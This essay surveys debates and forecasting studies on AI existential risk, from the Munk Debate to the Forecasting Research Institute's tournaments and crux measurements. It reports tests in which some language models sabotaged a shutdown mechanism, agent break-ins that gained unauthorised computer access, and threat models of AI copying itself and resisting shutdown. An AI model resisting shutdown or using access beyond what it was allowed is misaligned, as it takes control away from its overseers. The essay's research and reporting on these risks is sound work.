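Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their time looking for events to which they gave different odds based on their theories. They found few, because the theories differ mostly about the last years before very powerful AI, though they settled on one bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither man abandoned his main view, but some readers shifted theirs. One reader, who already agreed with Yudkowsky and thought he was mostly repeating his case against Hanson, was surprised to see that other readers had on average moved significantly towards Yudkowsky.

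### Aaronson and Pinker on scaling

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in June 2022 about whether larger language models would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. The exchange grew out of emails that also included Alexander, the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. OpenAI's GPT-3, then the best-known language model, wrote fluent text but made absurd mistakes. Pinker, Marcus, Davis and Hofstadter were more struck by the mistakes, and Aaronson and Alexander by the abilities. Aaronson published an essay by Pinker on his blog, with his own reply and then Pinker's answer.

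Pinker questioned whether "general intelligence" means anything. He thought intelligence was a collection of mechanisms, each suited to particular problems, so it couldn't simply be increased until it became godlike. Aaronson replied that if someone could run a simulation of Albert Einstein a thousand times faster than the original, it would deserve to be called superintelligent, whatever the right theory of intelligence is. Pinker thought one could learn little from such imagined machines about what engineers could build.

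Pinker and Aaronson kept to the subject and treated each other with respect, but they were partly answering different questions. Pinker was asking whether the concept made sense, while Aaronson was asking what the machines would be able to do. Pinker also repeated an old objection, that people who fear AI imagine a tool with a lust for domination. At least one reader complained that Pinker still hadn't dealt with Russell's point about instrumental goals, although Russell had explained it to him on a podcast. Pinker resumed the dispute in 2026, in an exchange of letters with Alexander.

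### The Munk Debate

The most prominent staged debate took place on 22 June 2023 in a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives the motion as "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, argued for it. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Two years earlier, Mitchell had opposed a similar motion, which Russell defended, on the organiser's podcast, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

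Each debater gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Just before the event, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four for the Canadian outlet The Hub (2023), where they explained their arguments at more length than they could on stage.

Tegmark described three ways AI could cause human extinction. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with human welfare, much as people have wiped out species by clearing forests for money. Someone might use an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or people might gradually lose control, as companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. Bengio stressed malicious use and also relied on instrumental convergence. He said he didn't know when human-level AI would arrive, but that he would be worried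 even if it were twenty years away, because governments had taken decades to do very little about climate change.

LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to jet engine safety, which nobody could have worked out in 1930, before jet engines existed. He expected engineers to build AI step by step, beginning with systems much less intelligent than people, which they could run in isolation and switch off. If they couldn't make AI safe, they would stop, as they had with nuclear-powered cars. He said that good people outnumbered criminals and terrorists, were better funded, and would have the more powerful AI.

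Mitchell instead said that current systems have no desires or agency, and that exaggerated reporting had misled the public. For example, newspapers had written that the language model GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a visual puzzle for it, when a person had suggested the idea and typed everything in. She thought malicious use was the only plausible route to disaster, and that modern society, with its many layers, would probably withstand such misuse.

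So the two people arguing against the motion disagreed about a central question. Karl von Wendt, a writer who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, compared all four debaters in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Part of his comparison reads:

| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5–20 years | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
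| Could an AI escape control? | Yes | Yes | No, people won't build unsafe AI | No, AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Could malicious users cause a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | No, defenders will have better AI | No, AI won't make existing threats much worse |
| How large is the existential risk? | Over 10% | No figure | Like that of an asteroid strike | Negligible |

Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in a hundred million, which would make his estimate at least ten million times LeCun's. Bengio's entry in the last row read 10–50% until he wrote to von Wendt to correct it. The range came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop and was for the chance of superhuman AI, which even an attentive viewer had mistaken for the chance of catastrophe.

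Griffiths asked each debater which opposing argument deserved the most credence. Bengio and Tegmark didn't name one, and talked instead about regulation and growing awareness of the danger. LeCun said that the language models of the time were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if anyone managed to scale them up to human level, but that he didn't expect this to happen because they lacked essential parts. Bengio and Tegmark could have accepted most of that. LeCun's answer suggests that his confidence depended heavily on a technical forecast about which kind of AI would succeed, and a debate on that forecast would have been easier to judge than the one on the motion.

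#### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. When asked, 92% said they might change their minds, which Griffiths called possibly a record for the series. Von Wendt saw a final result of 61% to 39% at the end of the video, but the organiser later posted 64% to 36%. The later figure is the official one. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for the sceptics, which matches a fall from 67% to 64%.

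This result is weak evidence of who argued better. The electronic voting failed at the end, so the organiser asked for votes by email, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. A show of hands in the hall might have gone worse for Bengio and Tegmark, since von Wendt counted nearly a tie among the people visible behind the stage.

The sceptics also had the advantage of starting with fewer supporters. If one person in ten on each side had switched at random, support would have dropped from 67% to 63.6%, because more people would have left the larger side than joined it. That rounds to the official result of 64%, so the drop could have happened even if neither side was more persuasive.

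A swing is the difference between the share of the audience that moved one way and the share that moved the other, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) announced after a three-point swing that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their minds, but even if exactly the same people voted both times, anything from 3% to 69% of them could have switched. To find out how many people a debate persuades, an organiser has to link each person's two votes.

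#### Talking past each other

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, found five ways the two sides talked past each other. He openly supports the motion, but several of his criticisms also apply to his own side.

Byrnes noticed that LeCun denied the threat because people would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge it so that they would deal with it. He compares this to fires in cities. An outside observer can say that fires seldom spread through a city these days, but the fire chief can't take comfort in that, because it is true only as long as the fire department does its job. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary on the event, reports that Bengio made a similar point on stage. He told LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem meant admitting "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

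The debaters also drifted from the motion, which mentions no date or particular technology, to how soon dangerous AI might come and whether language models would lead to it. Byrnes says that if astronomers saw a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would deny it was an existential threat. He was especially annoyed with Bengio, who in his view almost conceded that the worry makes sense only if superhuman AI is less than twenty years away.

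Byrnes adds that both teams chose arguments partly for the mood they created. This may help win a vote, but it doesn't help anyone find out what is true. Both teams also kept turning to policy, as if believing in a danger meant supporting a ban. Byrnes himself thought the risk was very serious but was mildly against the ban on large training runs that some people were then proposing.

Byrnes's last complaint is that Mitchell used the AI ethicists' argument about distraction from present harms. He answers that any problem could be called a distraction from any other, and that the argument depends on the motion being false. If AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years, as he believes, it would deserve attention even if other problems got somewhat less. He is right that the argument can't show that the risk is small. But it is a reasonable argument about priorities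 for someone who, like Mitchell, already thinks the risk is small.

The motion caused much of this confusion, because "poses an existential threat" sets no minimum level of risk. On stage, Tegmark said his side was arguing only that the risk was not zero, while LeCun called it negligible, and a one-in-a-million risk would fit both descriptions. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that motions about slowing research or releasing advanced models openly would have produced a clearer disagreement.

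Byrnes also tried to identify what would have to change for the sceptics to agree with him. He thinks most of his disagreement with LeCun comes from LeCun's belief that he knows in outline how to build an obedient human-level AI. With Mitchell, he would first question her confidence that human-level AI is more than thirty years away, and then her demand for a tested mathematical model before taking a danger seriously. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, he writes, nobody could give a validated probability that the aliens would wipe people out, but it would still be wrong to call the danger negligible. His guesses about what divides him from LeCun and Mitchell are more specific than anything the debate itself produced, though neither of them has confirmed his account.

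Staged debates between researchers have since continued on a smaller scale. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* (2025) presents one between Yudkowsky and Mark Miller, a computer scientist and senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, a technology research organisation. The two have similar long-term goals but reach opposite conclusions about superintelligence.

### How much does one evening move an audience?

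The best measurement comes from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, because its survey linked each person's answers from before and after. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

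About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was the AI Impacts one about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Respondents also became a little more confident in their answers. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

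The effect depended strongly on how much people already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't move more just because they had started lower. The most likely explanation is that an argument changes people's minds mostly the first time they hear it, and those who had already heard Soares's case had already taken it into account. The last row is weak evidence because it depends on two people who lowered their estimates. People also rated their familiarity only after the event, when a persuasive talk may have changed their sense of how much they had known before.

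The study has larger weaknesses as evidence about debates. The speaker and the moderator ran it themselves, and Soares faced a moderator with a list of objections instead of an opponent who believed them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its estimates were already far above those of AI researchers. There was no comparison group, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher number, though the survey was anonymous. They interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that beliefs really changed, but a persuasive talk with no committed opponent would produce the same pattern whether or not its conclusion was true.

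Even so, the small size of the effect is informative. For one person, going from 50.5% to 56.9% means multiplying the odds by about 1.3, as weak evidence would. The audience was sympathetic and heard one of the most committed advocates of the case for an hour, yet it moved only this much, and most individuals did not change their views at all. In Toronto, where each side had two capable speakers, the measured net change was even smaller.

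One comment on von Wendt's article fits the pattern at Harvard. The commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but he ended up closer to Bengio's view because the sceptics had only said things he already knew and accepted.

### What changed the debaters' minds

Bengio is the clearest case of a participant who changed sides. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that a powerful AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he understood the argument intellectually but carried on with his work, because he believed human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

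This changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4 then showed further progress in reasoning, which he had thought would need new ideas. He moved his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. On that timeline, the argument he had read in 2019 applied to his own research.

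Russell's arguments still had an effect, because Bengio already knew what to worry about when the evidence appeared. A researcher who had never heard the argument might have seen ChatGPT only as good news. Bengio also says that it is hard to admit error "for ourselves and in the eyes of others". Debating on stage before a large audience that votes makes it harder.

Yudkowsky's one notable concession came about in a similar way. During the 2021 conversations, he said that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the view he had defended against Hanson. The previous decade of research had persuaded him of this error more than Hanson had, and recognising it made him more worried.

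### How the old predictions have fared

Both sides of the 2008 debate expected the wrong kind of AI. Hanson thought brain emulations would probably come first, and no one is close to building one. Yudkowsky expected progress to come from deep insights into how minds work, but the leading systems came mostly from training a fairly simple general design with enormous amounts of text and computing power. Hanson has been more accurate so far about the structure of the industry. Several very large companies have stayed close to one another in progress, and none has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. But Yudkowsky's central prediction is about what happens once AI can do AI research without people, which it can't do yet. Christiano's prediction about economic growth is also still open, since the world economy currently takes more than twenty years to double.

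AI has progressed further than GPT-3's blunders led some people to expect. Kestin and Soares note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems have since performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and have made new contributions to theoretical physics. This doesn't fully vindicate the idea that scaling alone would be enough, because developers also taught the later models to reason step by step through trial and error. Nor can test results refute Pinker's doubt about whether general intelligence is a coherent idea.

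LeCun's position in 2019 depended on competent engineers including safeguards that worked. Developers did include safeguards, but in 2025 testers at Palisade Research found that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish their tasks, in a few cases after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. This is close to Russell's coffee robot, though the setting was artificial and no one was harmed. The agent break-ins of 2026 also count against LeCun's expectation that engineers would keep immature systems safely isolated while learning to control them, and against Mitchell's picture of AI as a passive tool. Neither the tests nor the break-ins show that AI will cause an extinction, and LeCun can still say that engineers are finding and fixing faults, as they did with jet engines.

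LeCun made the most precise prediction of the Munk Debate in his interview with The Hub. He bet that autoregressive language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that are easier to control. Three and a half years into the bet, which runs until June 2028, the most capable systems are still built around such models.

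## What happened when worried experts and sceptical forecasters studied the question together?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice brought worried experts and sceptical forecasters together to work on AI risk for weeks or months. The participants had no audience to win over and far more time than the speakers in Toronto, but their estimates of the risk hardly changed. In the second study they also stated, in numbers, what evidence would change their estimates, and their answers were more precise than anything the public debates produced.

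### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on AI or on another global danger, such as nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Both groups answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century.

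The organisers wanted participants to persuade each other, so they rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked in teams and went through four stages of discussion.

At the end of the study, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophes, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were more pessimistic about every danger, but the difference was largest for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. The groups disagreed about extinction even though they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

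Readers of the results suggested several reasons for the continuing disagreement. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never met the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI progress as hype, so he had not prepared a reply. Damien Laird wrote that the teams grew quieter as the tournament went on. If these critics were right, a longer conversation between better-prepared people should have brought the two sides closer.

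### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by opponents who agree in advance on the questions, the method and what results would support each side. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had each put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected their estimates to be above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

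The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. To count, an event had to kill everyone or cause a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than the usual meaning of existential risk because it excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under machine control.

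The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Both groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative. The institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

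| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer, with the gap in odds falling from a factor of about 333 to about 208. But much of this movement had little to do with the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the public and political reaction. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but doesn't kill everyone at first. The definition excluded that outcome, so this participant was hardly more optimistic than before.

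Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. One of the five had begun at 0.000001%. On a call, this participant guessed that events in the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing the forecast, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now, a principle that Cowen and Hanson's test for honest disagreement also depends on. The participant did so, raising the estimate tenfold and later tenfold again.

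The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news for eight weeks without talking to opponents, so nobody can tell how much of the small change came from the conversations. A lack of conversion is also not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about a third of scholars in adversarial collaborations clearly described a change of belief.

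#### Did they understand each other?

After the project, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Each group's summary of the other side's case closely matched that side's own. Sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The worried participants gave the same points when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics correctly reported the worried participants' concerns that alignment is an unsolved problem and that competition discourages caution.

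Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence in one place, and strong evidence in another, that poor engagement doesn't explain the disagreement. "Moderate" seems right, because people can recite an argument without grasping why others find it compelling, as Bengio did with Russell's argument in 2019. Three worried participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides still complained that the others misunderstood them. But the study rules out the simplest explanation, that sceptics have never heard the case for concern.

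#### Who was missing

The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is weak evidence of how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. In the tournament, the two groups' median estimates for extinction differed by a factor of about eight. The study also had only 11 people on each side, so its medians could have been different with other recruits.

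The more serious problem for the wider debate is that most of the sceptics were not AI specialists. Some said so when asked to forecast technical matters such as the price of computing power. None of the nine superforecasters was there as an AI researcher who, like LeCun, doubts the danger for technical reasons. The other two sceptics came from the tournament's pool of experts, which included people from outside AI. The study therefore shows that skilled generalists can hear the worried case at length without changing their minds, but not how a sceptical AI researcher would have responded or whether such a person might have persuaded the worried side.

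### Measuring a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The researchers selected 33 and asked participants to spend about ten minutes forecasting each. They also asked for forecasts taking about an hour each on four questions, some of which repeated an earlier one in more detail. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was, then gave a conditional forecast, the probability they would assign to existential catastrophe if they learned that the event had happened.

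These answers also determine what each person should think if the event doesn't happen. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower her estimate to 15.7%, because 35% of 28 plus 65% of 15.7 is 20.

#### Value of information

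The value of information measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer to a question. An event that would transform a person's view but almost certainly won't happen has a low value, and so does a likely event that would barely change it. If *p* is the person's present estimate and *q* the estimate after learning the answer, the size of the change is

D(q) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

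and the value of information is

P(yes) × D(estimate if yes) + P(no) × D(estimate if no)

Because of the base-10 logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would if the researchers simply subtracted percentages. For Alice, D is about 0.0080 if the answer is yes and 0.0027 if it is no. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217 to her. The question about copying and shutdown is therefore worth about 2% of a perfect answer, roughly as much as the best questions were worth to the worried group as a whole.

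Questions that suited a particular individual were somewhat more informative. For the median worried participant, the best question was about 5% as informative as a perfect answer would be, and for the median sceptic about 10%.

A sceptic's estimates can't be expected to move much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

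#### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination applies the same idea to two people. It is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. The researchers measured disagreement by calculating D in both directions and adding the results. One is what Alice would gain by adopting Bob's estimate if Bob is right, and the other is what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if she is right. A positive value means the answer should bring them closer, and a negative value means it should drive them apart.

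The two people often disagree about how likely the event is, so the calculation needs a compromise forecast. The researchers used the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the two odds multiplied together). For example, a sceptic called Blake in the report gave a 15% chance that an evaluator would find AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown by 2030. Yael, a worried participant, gave it 31.5%, so their compromise forecast is about 22%.

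| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would widen the gap in percentage points. But it is the less likely outcome, so on average the gap shrinks by about one point, or about 5% of their disagreement on the logarithmic scale. Nearly all of that reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if there is no positive finding.

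Yael's own forecasts imply no such decline. With a 31.5% chance of a positive finding, the possible rise and fall in Yael's estimate cancel out exactly. The expected narrowing appears only because the compromise forecast gives some weight to Blake's view that the finding is less likely. The measure therefore shows that Blake and Yael predict different things about the next few years, and that the outcome will count against one prediction more than the other. It doesn't show that each expects to be persuaded.

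### What would change each side's mind

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so the figures in a row may not fit together exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Worried estimate of catastrophe if yes / no | Sceptical estimate of catastrophe if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
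| An evaluator finds AI able to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
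| A panel accepts a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 20% / 21% | 1% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

For both groups, the most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became worried, and worried participants if alignment researchers became less so. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects evidence rather than conformity, since a change of mind among people whose reasoning you trust suggests they have seen something important. The sceptics had little such trust in alignment researchers, though, and seven of the nine who answered the question about them said the answer would make no difference.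 This question was the most likely to increase disagreement, because the worried participants would react to the answer and most of the sceptics would not.

The groups shared none of their top five questions, apart from an interest in their own peers. The worried participants mostly wanted to know about alignment. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would invent a technology that could kill everybody, and whether AI would seek power in practice. An experiment that reassures one side may therefore mean little to the other.

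Several subjects prominent in public arguments proved almost useless for changing either side's mind. The median person on each side would not change their view of the risk because of faster American economic growth by 2030, a law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed, or AI becoming a partisan issue. In some cases the problem was how the question was worded. Both sides thought instrumental convergence mattered, for instance, but four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not have changed the median view on either side, partly because some participants considered such demonstrations too easy to produce.

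On a longer-term question, the worried group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic's forecast was below the lowest in the worried group. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, because it would show that AI was powerful, and eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, because it would show that people could control powerful AI. Opponents who argue about whether AI will transform the economy may first need to settle what would follow if it did.

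People's ability to answer such conditional questions is doubtful. The researchers asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. In the ten-minute version, the median worried participant would have raised the risk of existential catastrophe to 37% after such events. In the one-hour version, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Several worried participants expected new policies to change their estimates very little, yet three of them lowered their estimates that spring because of the political response. The rankings of many questions also depended heavily on who happened to be in the sample.

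### The METR question

Of the questions about the period to 2030, the one about replication, resources and shutdown had the most potential to reduce disagreement. It asked about a finding by ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, or by a similar group. The researchers paired each worried participant with each sceptic, making 121 pairs. This question ranked first for 49 pairs, while the next best ranked first for only seven.

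It appealed to both sides because it would make a theoretical argument testable. Most sceptics thought the danger plausible in theory and wanted to see it in a working system. Many of the worried participants expected such a system soon, so several years without one would reassure them. They disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that catastrophe was closer, while others would be slightly relieved that evaluators had caught the problem in time. One sceptic replied that models might have these abilities only barely, and that having an ability is different from using it to harm people.

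The strict terms require an evaluator to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make workable plans to copy themselves without human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist shutdown outside a controlled environment. The evaluator must reach this conclusion under real conditions or in close simulations of them.

By late 2026 there was evidence for parts of this. The agent break-ins of that year showed that models can gain unauthorised access to computers, which is one way of obtaining resources, and the Palisade Research tests showed some resistance to shutdown. But the agents were not copying themselves, and the shutdown tests were artificial, so neither meets the question's requirements. Still, this evidence makes the sceptics' median forecast of 1% look too low and the worried group's 25% look more reasonable.

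A positive finding would still leave a wide gap between the two groups. By their own forecasts, the median sceptic would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median worried participant would stay at about 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people probably imagine different events when they read the same question. A worried participant may picture an AI that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a model that meets the criteria on a technicality. If they saw the same event, they might react more alike than their forecasts suggest.

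### Agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period, a thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a future in which the median person rates their life below 4 out of 10. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

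| When the first such outcome occurs | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics expected AI's consequences to take much longer than the worried group did, but they didn't think AI was harmless. They gave a median 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen.

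The sceptics expected this long delay partly because they thought some important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, which handled most situations long before they could handle all of them. They also expected physical abilities to lag behind mental ones, and they gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but choose not to deploy it widely, while the worried group gave that a 4% chance.

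The two groups' forecasts agree partly because one category covers very different outcomes. Before 2100, the bad futures that worried participants forecast are mostly extinction, with a median of 12% for AI intentionally killing everyone. The sceptics gave that 0.02%. Their 7.6% comes almost entirely from futures in which humanity survives but people live badly or die in large numbers. No one has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and many participants called their long-range numbers rough guesses.

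The finding is still useful for policy because several sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance.

### Why views held firm

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found little support for the idea that the two sides hadn't listened to each other. Different expectations about events before 2030 explained only a small part, since learning the answer to the best single question would remove about 5% of the disagreement. They didn't ask about the combined effect of several surprises, which could be much larger. Different long-term expectations explained more, especially those about how soon AI will surpass people at everything and how likely it is to acquire goals that lead to human extinction.

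The researchers' remaining explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics doubted that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would disappear within decades, while the worried experts doubted that people could live safely beside something more intelligent than they are, given that many other large mammals died out after humans arrived.

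One worried participant described how this affects the arithmetic. Sceptics list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities. If extinction requires five steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 3%. Worried people list the things that must go right. If survival requires five of those, also at 50% each, the chance of survival is about 3%. Both calculations are valid, but they can't both describe the same future. Each depends on first deciding whether survival or extinction is the default outcome.

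This account fits what participants wrote, but the researchers reached it mainly by reading those comments and didn't measure how anyone reasons in general. They also mention possible differences in professional training, personality and social incentives. For example, the sceptics met deadlines more reliably and answered more emails. None of this shows which group is right. If personality differences contribute to the disagreement, more weeks of the same conversation would probably achieve little.

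### How the short-term forecasts turned out

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

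| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022, superforecasters had expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and experts in 2030.

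Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected faster technological change in general, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue.

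The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither camp can cite its short-term record as proof that it is right about 2100.

The AI results still weaken the sceptics' case somewhat. In the 2023 study, the sceptics placed most of their probability of severe harm after 2100, because they expected AI to take a long time to become dominant. If AI is developing faster than they thought, they should move some of that probability into this century, though it is unclear how much. The four AI results all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The sceptics also had reasons for doubt that don't depend on speed, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

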